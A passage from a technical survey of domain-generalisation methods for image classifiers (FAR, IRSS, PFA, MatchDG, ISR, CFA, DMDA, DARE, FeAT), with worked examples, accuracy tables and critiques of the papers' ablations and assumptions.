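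- Robust features must give the correct class for both pictures, and a loss on the angle between the two feature vectors pulls them together.
- Non-robust features must give the correct class for the clean picture and a wrong class for the attacked one. A reversed gradient trains the encoder to make this error.

A loss between each pair of parts discourages overlap, and a decoder has to rebuild the intermediate features from all three parts so that no information is lost. The final classifier uses the robust part. All of these steps happen in every training batch, so the two questions give the split a logical order but are not separate training phases.

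Non-robust features can have the same overall distribution in both domains and yet predict different classes. Colour in Colored MNIST does this, so matching overall distributions cannot remove it. The split succeeds here because the attack creates a domain in which these features predict the wrong class, and the network can learn from that domain. Photographs and sketches don't provide such a domain. A background that misleads only in some future domain still predicts the class correctly in all the training domains, so the same loss would have no errors from which to identify it.

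On CIFAR-10, the robust features gave 83.5% accuracy on clean pictures and 58.0% under the PGD attack, compared with 86.2% and 45.6% for ordinary adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, a harder combination of four attacks, they reached 53.6%, less than a point above the best of the older defences in the comparison. On CIFAR-100, one of those defences did better under AutoAttack, with 29.3% compared with 27.9%. New types of attack are the closest thing to a new domain in these experiments. On Tiny-ImageNet, the method reached 28.3% against an attack with a different kind of size limit from the one used in training, compared with 4.9% for ordinary adversarial training.

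The domain-specific features were also useful. The discriminator recognised attacked pictures almost perfectly, so Wang and colleagues could send clean pictures to an ordinary network, which raised clean accuracy to 96.2%. An attacker who also targeted the discriminator might undo this gain.

These results do not show how accurate the method is on new visual domains, because every test picture, attacked or not, comes from the same dataset as the training pictures. The experiments also compare the complete method with other defences without testing it with any part removed. Some of the improvement may come from varying the strength and number of steps of the attacks during training. It is therefore unknown whether separating robust from non-robust features adds anything to removing domain-specific features alone.

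### Removing style, then backgrounds

FAR's alignment loss and the discriminator above both require domain labels for the pictures. *Invariant Representation Learning via Decoupling Style and Spurious Features* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that doesn't need them. It assumes that a picture combines three things: the target object, other objects and background, and a style such as cartoon or photograph. Only the target object determines the class label. Two cartoons of elephants share a style but may have different backgrounds, so removing the style would not remove the background.

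Their method, IRSS, first infers the styles. It takes the mean and variance of the outputs of several convolutional layers, which reflect a picture's style, and uses them to sort the pictures into two clusters with k-means. IRSS then trains as DANN does, but with a style discriminator that learns to recognise these clusters instead of domains.

IRSS then clusters the resulting representations again, into five groups for PACS and four for Office-Home. It treats these groups as environments and applies an IRM penalty across them. One version uses IRMv1 and the other uses BIRM, which measures how much better a head fitted to one environment alone would predict that environment's labels.

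The order rests on Li and colleagues' expectation that the clusters will reflect backgrounds once style is gone. Before alignment, style may well be the largest difference between pictures, so clustering would just recover the styles. But the encoder is also learning to separate the classes, so even after alignment the clusters may reflect classes instead of backgrounds, and the IRM penalty would then compare groups of classes. IRSS also forms new environments in each batch. With 192 pictures in a PACS batch, an environment has about 38 on average, spread over as many as seven classes, so estimates of the penalty will be noisy.

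Training does not complete one step before starting the other. IRSS updates the style clusters only occasionally and the environments in every batch, but each update minimises one joint loss:

classification loss + λ₁ · IRM penalty + λ₂ · entropy loss − λ₃ · style discriminator's loss.

The entropy loss is meant to encourage clear boundaries between classes. The separation is "gradual" only in that the second clustering uses features that the style discriminator has already somewhat affected.

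With a ResNet-18, the BIRM version reached 84.4% on PACS, against 79.1% for ERM and 75.9% for IRM alone. On Office-Home it reached 64.6%, against 58.2% for ERM. The largest gain over ERM was on the animals in NICO, a dataset that groups pictures by context, including background and pose. IRSS with the IRMv1 penalty reached 91.4% there, against 75.9% for ERM and 59.2% for IRM. This fits the idea that the second step deals with backgrounds, but there is no ablation on NICO to confirm it.

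On PACS, accuracy rose most on sketches, from 67.7% with ERM to 79.5%, and fell by a point on photographs. FAR similarly gained 5.5 points on sketches and lost 0.8 on photographs. Li and colleagues suggest that photographs contain more spurious features than the other styles, including some that are new at test time. Another possible reason is that the pretrained network already handles photographs well, so matching them to drawings is more likely to reduce accuracy.

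The ablation on PACS removes one component at a time from the BIRM version:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.52% |
| Without the IRM penalty | 81.91% |
| Without the inferred style clusters | 82.23% |
| Without the style discriminator's loss | 82.52% |
| Without the entropy loss | 83.34% |
| Full IRSS | 84.38% |

Every component helps, but the table does not show that the first step makes the second more effective. Compared with ordinary training, style alignment and the entropy loss together gain 2.39 points, the IRM penalty and the entropy loss together gain 3.00, and all three gain 4.86. If style alignment were necessary for finding good environments, the combined gain should clearly exceed the sum of the separate ones. That sum is 5.39, but it counts the entropy loss twice, and no run measures the entropy loss alone. The figures are therefore compatible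 with style alignment and the IRM penalty making independent gains that add up.

### A curriculum from similar to dissimilar domains

*Curriculum Domain Generalization for Computer Vision*, a master's thesis from Sabancı University (Serpoosh, 2025), presents Progressive Feature Alignment (PFA), a method that trains in stages. PFA extends *ADRMX* (Demirel, Aptoula and Ozkan, 2023), which trains two ResNet-50 networks side by side, one to produce label features and the other to produce domain features. ADRMX subtracts the domain features from the label features to get a vector z_inv, and an adversarial discriminator trains the network to remove domain information from this vector.

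ADRMX then creates artificial examples by adding the domain features of one picture to the z_inv of another that shows the same class in a different domain. For instance, it can combine the "cartoon" features of one elephant with the domain-invariant features of a photographed elephant, and the classifier has to recognise the result as an elephant. At test time ADRMX uses only the label network and its classifier, so z_inv is purely a training aid. Demirel and colleagues deliberately keep the domain information in the label features because paintings and cartoons, for example, may share colour patterns that help identify an animal.

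Serpoosh objects that mixing features from very different domains can produce unrealistic examples. PFA measures how far apart two domains are for each class, by taking the distance between the class's average domain features in each and dividing it by the spread within the class. Training then runs in three stages:

1. For the first 1,500 steps, PFA mixes only pairs of domains whose distance is at most 0.6.
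2. Up to step 3,500, it also mixes pairs with a distance of up to 0.75.
3. For the remaining 1,500 steps, it mixes all pairs.

PFA recalculates the distances every 20 steps. The number of pairs that qualify may vary greatly between stages. When the test domain is Product, the catalogue-style pictures in Office-Home, the average distances between pairs of training domains are 0.68, 0.79 and 0.82. Based on those averages, no pair would qualify in the first stage and only one would in the second.

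PFA also replaces ADRMX's sum with a weighted average, in which the domain features have weight α and z_inv has weight 1 − α. For a distance D, the formula is

α = 0.5 ± 0.2 · (1 − D/0.7),

where the sign depends on the order of the two domains. According to the text, distant domains should get a very unequal mixture, to avoid unrealistic half-and-half examples. The formula has the opposite effect: α is 0.7 or 0.3 for identical domains and exactly 0.5 at a distance of 0.7. At the average distances that the thesis lists for Office-Home, which run from 0.48 to 0.82, α never differs from 0.5 by more than about 0.06.

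This makes the main ablation hard to explain:

| Version | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| ADRMX | 83.0% | 68.3% |
| PFA with random pairs | 84.0% | 69.7% |
| PFA with curriculum, α fixed at 0.5 | 85.1% | 68.8% |
| Full PFA | 88.6% | 75.2% |

With α fixed, the curriculum is 1.1 points better than random pairs on PACS but 0.9 points worse on Office-Home. Letting α vary should change the Office-Home mixtures only slightly, yet it accounts for 6.4 of the 6.9 points that full PFA gains over ADRMX on that dataset.

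Other results in the thesis are also reasons for caution. Whenever Serpoosh changed a single setting, such as the threshold of 0.7 or the weight of one loss, Office-Home accuracy fell to between 69.0% and 70.4%. Changes to such different settings, in either direction, don't usually remove most of the gain. In the ablation on how often to update the distances, the default version scores 70.8% on Office-Home, not 75.2%. If the lower figure is right, full PFA beats random pairs there by 1.1 points instead of 5.5.

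A further experiment weakens the case for a strict order. Serpoosh departed from the curriculum by adding random pairs to the early stages, 10% in the first and 20% in the second. The average over the four test domains stayed at 88.6% on PACS and 75.2% on Office-Home.

### Whether the order itself helps

The methods start from different assumptions about which features can safely go first, and the assumptions fail in different cases.

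| Method | Order of separation | Where the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| FAR | Reduce what differs between domains, then restore what makes predictions more certain | A non-robust feature also makes predictions more certain |
| Wang and colleagues | Set aside what reveals the domain, then divide the rest by its predictions under attack | No training domain makes the non-robust features predict the wrong class |
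| IRSS | Remove style, then group pictures by what remains | Background and style go together, as with sketches on blank paper |
| PFA | Mix similar domains, then dissimilar ones | Similar domains share the same non-robust features |

PFA's assumption is about how easily the network learns, and may conflict with the aim of separating features. Two cameras in the same valley are easy to mix, but they probably record the same trees and animals. The pairs that PFA postpones are the most likely to expose a non-robust feature.

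Neither paper reports an experiment that isolates the effect of staging by changing only the order and keeping the losses, network and data fixed. IRSS could be tested by forming the environments before aligning the styles, and FAR by training its two gates one after the other and comparing the result with joint training. The papers' ablations remove whole losses or modules, so they don't separate the effect of the order from that of the extra components. FAR's gains are unlikely to come from added capacity, since it has 11.57 million parameters against 11.23 million for the baseline, but its extra losses could account for them without any benefit from the order.

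PFA comes closest to a controlled test because random pairs and the curriculum can use the same network and losses. If the random version also mixed features in equal parts, the comparison with α fixed at 0.5 isolates the effect of which pairs are used and when. In that comparison, there was a small gain on one dataset and a small loss on the other.

The theory behind Iterative Feature Matching offers little support for these designs, because its guarantee depends on using new domains in each round and leaving classification until the end. FAR, IRSS and PFA reuse the same training domains throughout, and their classification loss shapes the features from the first step. A non-robust feature that predicts the training labels well therefore keeps its advantage at every stage.

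## Finding matched pairs or stable directions first, then training on them

One way to remove that advantage is to decide what the network should keep before training the classifier. The first stage can find matching pictures of similar objects from different domains, or directions in the representation that do not vary between domains. The second stage trains on those matches or directions, as in Iterative Feature Matching.

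### Why matching each class is not enough

*Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2020) argues that class-conditional alignment is the wrong requirement when the objects within a class differ. If one camera records mostly adult gazelles and another mostly calves, an accurate description of the animals has a different distribution at each camera. A penalty that enforces class-conditional alignment then pushes the encoder away from that description.

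Their numerical example has one robust feature x_c, and the label is 1 when x_c is at least zero. Each domain adds its own offset α, and the learner sees x₁ = x_c + α and x₂ = α. All values are uniformly distributed over the ranges in the table.

| | α | x_c, label 1 | x_c, label 0 | x₁, label 1 | x₁, label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
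| Training domain 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Test domain | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

Within each class, x₁ has the same distribution in both training domains, and a threshold of 1.5 separates the classes perfectly. In the test domain, the same threshold misclassifies three quarters of the examples with label 1, so accuracy is 62.5%. The feature x₁ − x₂ equals x_c and predicts the label correctly in every domain, but a class-conditional penalty discourages its use because its ranges differ between the training domains. IRM would not help, since the same classifier on x₁ is optimal in both training domains.

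The example is contrived, because the offsets exactly cancel the differences in x_c. Mahajan and colleagues also prove that class-conditional alignment works if x_c has the same distribution within each class in every domain. Their second experiment meets this condition, but class-conditional methods still fail. One of its two features separates the classes with a single threshold, but is uninformative for 10% of the points in the second training domain and all points in the test domain. The other feature is divided into seven "slabs" that alternate between the classes, and it predicts the class correctly 90% of the time in every domain.

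ERM scored 57.6% in the test domain, and three class-conditional methods scored between 55.9% and 64.7%, probably because a network learns the simple feature first and can then satisfy the penalty by shifting it only slightly. The proof also assumes noise-free labels, but the labels are noisy with respect to the slab feature. Accuracy rose to 77.8% when training penalised the distance between points from different domains in the same slab. That penalty uses information about the robust feature that a learner would not normally have.

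### MatchDG: learning which pictures to pair

Mahajan and colleagues define an object as a set of inputs that share the same robust features, such as photographs of one person from several angles. If the learner knows which inputs show the same object, it can minimise

classification loss + λ · Σ dist(φ(x_j), φ(x_k)),

where the sum runs over pairs from different domains that show the same object. This penalty does not require the overall distribution of gazelles to match. A camera that records only calves can keep its own distribution, as long as each calf has a representation close to that of its partner.

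Most datasets contain no such pairs. A photograph of a dog in PACS has no sketch of the same dog. MatchDG therefore estimates the pairs first:

1. Pair each picture with a random picture of the same class from another domain.
2. Train an encoder to bring the two pictures of each pair together and to push pictures of other classes away.
3. Every few passes through the data, give each picture a new partner, the nearest picture of the same class from another domain in the current representation. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until training converges.
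4. Compute the final pairs from the resulting representation.
5. Train a new network from scratch with the classification loss and the distance penalty on those pairs.

Steps 1 to 4 form the first phase. Its loss for a pair (j, k) is

−ln [ exp(s_jk/τ) / (exp(s_jk/τ) + Σᵢ exp(s_ji/τ)) ],

where s is the cosine similarity of two representations and i runs over the pictures in the batch that belong to other classes. With τ = 0.05, the value in the experiments, small differences in similarity matter a great deal. If the partner has similarity 0.9 and a single picture of another class has 0.8, the loss is 0.13. If both have 0.9, it is 0.69.

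The method assumes that any two pictures of the same class are closer in their robust features than two pictures of different classes. The numerical example above violates this assumption, because two examples with label 1 can have x_c values of 0 and 3, while some examples with label 0 have x_c just below zero. Moving each class more than 1.5 further from zero, with a suitable change in the offsets, restores the assumption, but class-conditional alignment still fails.

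Even where the assumption holds, the loss never pushes two gazelles apart, so an encoder that mapped all gazelles to one point and all zebras to another would score very well on it. The nearest gazelle would then be an arbitrary match. Finding good pairs therefore depends on the encoder retaining some differences within each class that the loss does not require.

With true pairs and unlimited data, a theorem guarantees that, for some value of λ, the second-phase classifier with the lowest loss is the best one that uses only robust features. The theorem also requires the domain's effect on an object to be partly random, which is not true in Rotated MNIST, where each domain turns every digit by one fixed angle. An encoder could learn a separate correction for each training angle, which would satisfy the penalty but fail at a new angle. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge this and conjecture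 that limits on model size discourage such solutions.

They still test mainly on rotated digits and rotated pictures of clothing, because the true pairs are known for these images. The table gives accuracy at the held-out angles of 0° and 90°.

| Training domains | ERM | Random pairs | MatchDG | True pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, five angles from 15° to 75° | 93.0% | 93.4% | 95.1% | 96.0% |
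| Digits, 30° and 45° | 59.7% | 63.8% | 69.7% | 80.4% |
| Clothing, five angles from 15° to 75° | 77.9% | 77.0% | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| Clothing, 30° and 45° | 26.1% | 26.9% | 33.0% | 41.8% |

MatchDG helps most when there are few training angles and the test angles are far outside their range. On the easier DomainBed version, which holds out one of six angles at a time and uses all 70,000 digits, MatchDG averaged 97.6% and ERM averaged 98.0%. On PACS with a ResNet-50, MatchDG scored 86.1% and ERM scored 85.7%.

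The chest X-ray results are mixed. The task is to detect pneumonia in images from three sources. To create a non-robust feature, Mahajan and colleagues shifted all the healthy images downwards in the training domains but not in the test domain. MatchDG gained 3.1 points over ERM on one held-out source and lost 1.9 and 0.2 on the others. A hybrid version also pairs images with altered copies of themselves, which certainly show the same object. It gained 9.2 points on the first source and 4.2 on the third, and lost 0.3 on the second. The alterations include random crops, which move the lungs within the frame, so these pairs directly discourage the network from using vertical position. This may explain much of the gain.

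### Invariant-feature Subspace Recovery: finding directions

MatchDG pairs individual pictures, whereas Invariant-feature Subspace Recovery (ISR), the method of Wang and colleagues for the linear Gaussian model, needs only averages or covariances. With d_c robust and d_s non-robust features, ISR-Mean has four steps:

1. For one class, compute the mean input in each training domain.
2. Apply principal component analysis to these means, to find the directions along which they vary and those along which they do not.
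3. Keep the d_c directions with the least variation and project all the data onto them.
4. Fit a linear classifier to the projected data from all the training domains by ERM.

A case with one robust feature z_c and one non-robust feature z_e is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the learner sees

x₁ = z_c + 2z_e and x₂ = z_c + z_e,

so neither input is robust by itself. For the positive class, z_c has mean 1 and variance 1 in both domains. The feature z_e has mean 3 and variance 1 in the first domain, and mean 1 and variance 4 in the second. All the means change sign for the negative class.

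The positive class then has mean input (7, 4) in the first domain and (3, 2) in the second. Their average is (5, 3), and subtracting it leaves (2, 1) and (−2, −1). The covariance matrix of these two points has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), with eigenvalues 5 and 0. The eigenvector for 0 is proportional to (1, −2), so ISR-Mean keeps

x₁ − 2x₂ = (z_c + 2z_e) − 2(z_c + z_e) = −z_c.

The non-robust feature has cancelled out. If the classes are equally common, the classifier fitted in step 4 predicts the positive class when 2x₂ > x₁ and is 84.1% accurate in every domain.

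ISR-Cov finds the same direction from covariances. Within the positive class, the covariance matrix has rows (5, 3) and (3, 2) in the first domain, and (17, 9) and (9, 5) in the second. Their difference has rows (12, 6) and (6, 3), with eigenvalues 15 and 0, and the eigenvector for 0 is again proportional to (1, −2). ISR-Mean needs the mean of z_e to differ between the two domains, while ISR-Cov needs its variance to differ. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* also extends ISR-Mean to regression, which again needs d_s + 1 domains.

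Unlike IRM, neither method has to solve a non-convex problem. Each does an eigenvalue calculation and then fits an ordinary logistic regression. In synthetic tests with five robust and five non-robust features, ISR-Mean matched the best invariant predictor once there were more than five training domains. ISR-Cov did so with two domains, provided the variances differed.

For real data, Wang and colleagues applied ISR to the representations of trained networks, keeping the encoder and replacing only the classifier head. The table gives accuracy on the worst combination of class and non-robust feature, such as water birds on land.

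| Dataset | ERM | With ISR-Mean | With ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |

These gains are large, but the tests are easier than domain generalisation because the "domains" are the values of the non-robust feature, such as land and water backgrounds in Waterbirds, and both values occur in the training and test data. The domain labels therefore identify the feature to remove. The ISR methods helped less on networks trained with GroupDRO, which uses the same labels to minimise the loss on the worst group. On Waterbirds, a GroupDRO network scored 90.8% alone, 90.4% with ISR-Mean and 91.0% with ISR-Cov.

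Which version works better also depends on the encoder. For a CLIP model with a newly fitted linear head, ISR-Mean raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 53.0% to 71.8%, while ISR-Cov raised it only to 55.8%.

### Compositional Feature Alignment: fixing the heads, then moving the features

ISR leaves the encoder unchanged and looks for suitable directions in its representation. Compositional Feature Alignment (CFA) first chooses the directions and then fine-tunes the encoder to fit them. Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Generalization via Compositional Feature Alignment*, start from a pretrained encoder whose representations have length one. Their method has two stages:

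1. Freeze the encoder and train two linear heads on its representation. The head W₁ predicts the class and the head W₂ predicts the domain. Every row of W₁ must be perpendicular to every row of W₂, so W₁W₂ᵀ = 0.
2. Freeze both heads and fine-tune the encoder.

Both stages minimise the same average loss,

(1/K) · class loss + (λ/E) · domain loss,

where K is the number of classes and E the number of domains. A theorem describes the lowest possible loss in the second stage, for an idealised encoder that can give each training picture any representation of length one. The representation of a picture of class y from domain e then has the form

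z = W₁ᵀa_y + W₂ᵀb_e,

with one part that depends only on the class and another that depends only on the domain. The class head computes W₁z = W₁W₁ᵀa_y, because the domain part vanishes. Unlike CORAL or DANN, CFA does not need to erase domain information, since the class head does not respond to it.

The purpose is to recognise unseen combinations of known classes and known domains. The training data might include clip-art horses and photographs of elephants, but no clip-art elephants. If the representation of a clip-art elephant still had the form above, the class head would recognise it. But the theorem covers only training pictures, and Wang and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the same structure for unseen combinations.

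This test differs from domain generalisation, in which the model has seen no pictures from the test domain and the domain head would have no row for it. A network could learn to keep clip-art style out of the class directions because it has seen many clip-art pictures, but still let in an unfamiliar style such as embroidery. Good results on unseen combinations are therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on unseen domains.

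CG-Bench, the benchmark from the same paper, adapts four existing datasets to this test. For Office-Home and DomainNet, it holds out the 20% of combinations on which CLIP does worst without fine-tuning. For iWildCam, it replaces the individual cameras with six broad domains, such as colour pictures from forests and greyscale pictures from savanna. The fourth dataset, FMoW, contains satellite images of five world regions. The table gives a CLIP encoder's accuracy on held-out combinations, which for FMoW is the accuracy in the worst region. "Averaged" means the final weights are the average of the weights before and after fine-tuning.

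| Dataset | Fine-tuning | CFA | Fine-tuning, averaged | CFA, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 51.0% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 56.9% |
| DomainNet | 7.5% | 7.3% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| iWildCam | 16.5% | 18.3% | 13.7% | 19.7% |
| FMoW | 38.7% | 41.6% | 40.6% | 36.6% |

CFA usually helps, but the problem remains far from solved. On familiar combinations in Office-Home, both CFA and ordinary fine-tuning scored 94.3%. Part of the gap between familiar and held-out combinations comes from the way the benchmark selects its hardest cases, since CLIP without fine-tuning scores 89.2% on the familiar ones and 50.3% on the held-out ones. On FMoW, simple reweighting, which shows the network equally many pictures from each region, scored 41.8%, about the same as CFA.

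The implementation departs from the theory in ways that make the gains harder to explain. A penalty encourages the two heads to be perpendicular but does not guarantee it. In the second stage, Wang and colleagues set λ to zero to save computation, after finding that its value made no difference to the results. The domain head then influences fine-tuning only through its earlier effect on the class head.

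With λ = 0, the loss is lowest when every representation lies entirely in the class directions and no longer has a domain part. Plots of DomainNet images after fine-tuning still show separate class and domain structure, which suggests that a few epochs of training stop well short of that optimum. Freezing the heads also made little difference compared with training them further, so the benefit may come mostly from a good starting point for the class head.

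### DMDA: pruning channels, then aligning the rest

Long, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Domain Generalization*, also object to treating a class as one unit. A picture of a running dog and a picture of a dog's head have little in common, so forcing their features to match could remove information about the body and legs. Their method, Discriminative Microscopic Distribution Alignment (DMDA), first removes channels that it treats as unstable, then aligns pictures within a class only if they have similar content.

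For the pruning, a small auxiliary classifier predicts the class from each channel's average activation. Its weight for channel i and class c measures how important that channel is for that class. The network keeps the channel if the weight is above a chosen percentile of the weights for that class, and otherwise multiplies it by zero. At the 30th percentile, for example, the gazelle mask would remove the 30% of channels with the lowest weights for gazelles, while the zebra mask would remove a different set.

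The masks come from the weights of an auxiliary classifier inside the network and act on features before they reach the next layer. This suggests joint training, with the masks changing as the classifier learns. Features pass through the mask before the alignment module compares them but, as in Feature Alignment and Restoration, this order does not imply separate training phases.

Long and colleagues motivate the pruning by comparing channels in an ordinary ResNet-18. For pictures of dogs, some channels that were rarely active in the training domains were often active in the test domain. They interpret these channels as carrying spurious correlations. However, the pruning rule keeps channels that help predict the training labels, without measuring how often they are active or how that varies between domains. In Colored MNIST, a channel for colour would therefore have a large weight and be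 kept.

*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) prunes during training and uses the agreement of gradients across domains to decide what to keep. This criterion at least compares domains, which the DMDA rule does not do directly. The paper argues that earlier pruning methods for domain generalisation react to differences in the output loss or prune only after training.

### How first-stage errors reach the second stage

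A second stage that trains on the first stage's output inherits the first stage's mistakes, which in MatchDG are wrong pairs. If a gazelle in profile is paired with one seen from the front, the penalty pushes the network to ignore differences between them that may be useful. Mahajan and colleagues measured the effect of wrong pairs by mixing true pairs with random pairs of the same class, for five training angles.

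| Share of true pairs | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| None (random pairs) | 93.4% | 77.0% |
| 25% | 93.8% | 77.8% |
| 50% | 94.0% | 78.0% |
| 75% | 94.7% | 78.9% |
| 100% | 96.0% | 81.6% |

Accuracy rises with every increase in the share of true pairs, and it rises most between 75% and 100%. Only 28.9% of MatchDG's own pairs were true for digits and 17.9% for clothing, yet it scored 95.1% and 80.9%, more than the mixture with 75% true pairs. A wrong partner that resembles the picture evidently does much less harm than a random one. Some of the difference may also come from the randomly chosen pictures that MatchDG adds to each batch in the second phase. It adds them because several pictures can be matched to the same partner, which would leave others out of training.

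The main safeguard is to update the pairs during the first phase. Without these updates, only 12.3% of the digit pairs and 7.7% of the clothing pairs were true matches. Training a new network in the second phase also limits the damage, because that network uses the pairs but not the representation that produced them. The second phase keeps the pairs fixed, so it cannot correct them.

Leaving the classification loss out of the first phase also seems to help. When a network was trained on random pairs and class labels together, its representation matched only 2.2% of digits to their true partners, compared with the 12.3% above for random pairs without a classification loss. The two runs also used different losses for the pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of finding pairs before training the classifier.

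In ISR, an error in the estimated means tilts the direction that the method keeps. Suppose that in the two-dimensional case the estimated mean of x₂ for the positive class in the second domain is 2.2 instead of 2. ISR-Mean then keeps 0.9x₁ − 2x₂, which equals −1.1z_c − 0.2z_e. In a new domain where z_e has mean −3 for the positive class and variance 1, accuracy falls from 84.1% to 67.3%. The second stage cannot undo the error because it has only this one direction to use. An error of this size would be typical with about a dozen positive examples per domain. More examples reduce the error, but the tilt grows if the non-robust means of the two domains are close together.

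ISR-Cov has the same difficulty when the variances are close. Wang and colleagues therefore propose repeating the calculation for many pairs of domains and averaging the resulting subspaces. But Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI each have only two domains, so this averaging isn't possible on them.

A wrong value for the number of non-robust directions also affects the classifier trained afterwards. With two domains, ISR-Mean can detect only one non-robust direction, so the experiments on real data assume that only one exists. If a network represents the background along ten directions, the classifier can still use the other nine. For ISR-Cov, the number is a setting to tune. Removing too many directions may also discard robust features, which could be why average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.1% to 90.1% as worst-group accuracy rose.

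In practice, Wang and colleagues shrink the features along the non-robust directions instead of deleting them. The classifier can then still use a robust feature that the first stage misjudged as non-robust, but it also keeps some access to features that really are non-robust.

CFA depends on domain labels, and Wang and colleagues tested it with missing and incorrect labels. On held-out combinations in Office-Home, accuracy was 54.3% with all the labels and 53.4% with only 10% of them. Domains are easy to recognise from style, so a few labels are enough to train the domain head. When CLIP predicted the labels and got 61.5% of them right, accuracy fell to 52.0%, only one point above ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues also chose the settings for each stage using a validation set of held-out combinations, so the first stage had some help that would not be available for combinations with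 no labelled data.

During training, DMDA uses the true label to choose which mask to apply, but at test time it has to use the network's own prediction. If the network misclassifies a zebra as a gazelle, it applies the gazelle mask, which may remove the channels that would have revealed the mistake. The network is never trained with a wrong mask, and the pruning rule does not correct for one. Such errors are also likely to be most common in a new domain, where predictions are least reliable.

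## Does the fault lie in the features or in the classifier?

Accuracy on an unseen domain depends on both the encoder and the classifier head. If a model that identifies animals fails on images from a new camera, its representation may lack the features needed to identify the animal, or the representation may contain them but the head relies on the background instead. These faults need different remedies. An alignment penalty changes the encoder, whereas Invariant-feature Subspace Recovery can keep the encoder unchanged and replace only the head.

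### Refitting the head with labels from the test domain

One way to separate the two faults is to freeze the encoder and give the head data that it would not normally have. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, did this on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and DomainNet. For each held-out domain they compared three approaches:

1. Ordinary training, in which the whole network learns from the training domains only.
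2. An encoder from a ResNet-50 that ERM had fine-tuned on the training domains, now frozen, with a new linear head fitted to labelled pictures from all the domains, including the test domain.
3. An ideal case, in which the whole network trains on all the domains.

The test images were always separate from the training images. The second approach scored roughly 10 to 15% above the state of the art at the time. It usually came close to the ideal case and sometimes beat it, though on a few domains it fell about 5% short. It reached this accuracy without training the encoder on the test domain, so most of the shortfall in ordinary training came from the head.

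A linear head might be able to fit almost anything if the representation has thousands of entries. To check this, Rosenfeld and colleagues repeated the test on the pretrained encoder without fine-tuning it. The new head did not reliably do well on those features, even with labels from the test domain, so fine-tuning on the training domains must have made the features more useful on the unseen domain. When they reduced the number of entries in the representation, the refitted head still beat ordinary ERM, but by less.

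The result shows that a good head exists for these features, but not that anyone could find it without test labels. Suppose a certain pencil stroke appears only in sketches, and mostly in sketches of horses. The refitted head can learn from the labelled sketches that the stroke indicates a horse, but photographs and paintings contain no evidence of this. The stroke might also indicate something else in another artist's sketches, so high accuracy after refitting does not prove that the features are robust.

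Because a single head has to fit all the domains at once, the test rules out misleading success from a rule that works only in the test domain. In Colored MNIST, a head fitted to the test domain alone could reach 90% accuracy by reversing the colour rule. Across all three domains, weighted equally, colour predicts the label correctly only 60% of the time and shape 75%, so a head fitted to all of them would rely on shape.

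Rosenfeld and colleagues also tried to find a better head without test labels. Their method, Domain-Adjusted Regression (DARE), rescales the frozen features of each training domain so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance one. It then fits one linear head, which must give every class the same probability at each domain's mean representation. The mean of a new domain should then have little effect on the predictions. DARE rescales the new domain's features with the average of the training domains' rescaling matrices.

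The table gives accuracy averaged over the held-out domains, with the same frozen features for every method. "Reweighted ERM" gives each training domain equal weight, whatever its size.

| Dataset | ERM | Reweighted ERM | IRM | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 66.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| PACS | 83.9% | 84.0% | 84.1% | 84.9% |
| VLCS | 77.9% | 78.1% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
| DomainNet | 40.1% | 41.9% | 42.0% | 42.4% |

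DARE's largest gain over ERM is 3.2 points, far less than the gain from test labels. On VLCS it gains nothing, even though rescaling raised the average cosine similarity between the best heads for different domains from 0.20–0.44 to 0.59–0.72. IRM does no better than reweighting, and its accuracy tended to fall as Rosenfeld and colleagues increased its penalty. They conclude that IRM's advantage over ERM in this setting comes mainly from reweighting the domains.

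### When the encoder has barely learned the robust feature

A new head cannot use a feature that the encoder does not compute. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studies how an encoder can fail to learn a feature. In its model, a small two-layer network learns from two features. The robust feature agrees with the label with probability 1 − α in every domain, and the non-robust feature agrees with probability 1 − βₑ, which varies between domains.

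With linear units, each step of ERM increases the network's weight on a feature in proportion to the average of

s / (1 + eᵐ),

where s is +1 if the feature agrees with the label and −1 if it does not, and m is the network's output multiplied by the label (+1 or −1). At the start m is close to zero, so the weights grow at rates proportional to 1 − 2α and 1 − 2β, where β is the average of βₑ. In Colored MNIST these are 0.5 for shape and 0.7 for colour. ERM therefore learns both features, but learns colour faster. Chen and colleagues prove that if the non-robust feature is the better predictor on average, it gains more at every step. This explains how ERM can fail on a new domain and still leave useful features for a refitted head.

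The IRM penalty, which they add next, is zero if the network outputs zero for every input, so a network that starts near zero learns neither feature when the penalty weight is very large. If ERM has already learned both features well, the next IRM step strengthens the robust feature and weakens the non-robust one. But if ERM has learned the non-robust feature and barely learned the robust one, the next IRM step weakens the robust feature too. These last two results cover only one training step of a linear network, so the broader claim that networks rarely learn new features from invariance penalties depends on experiments.

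Their remedy, Feature Augmented Training (FeAT), learns features in rounds before any invariance penalty is applied:

1. Train the encoder and a head on all the training data.
2. Put the examples that the model classifies correctly in a retention set Dʳ, and the others in an augmentation set Dᵃ.
3. Train the encoder further with a new, randomly initialised head.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a new head can no longer fit the training data well enough. The final head is the average of the heads from all the rounds.

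The loss in round k is

maxᵢ L(Dᵢᵃ; w_k, φ) + λ Σᵢ L(Dᵢʳ; wᵢ, φ),

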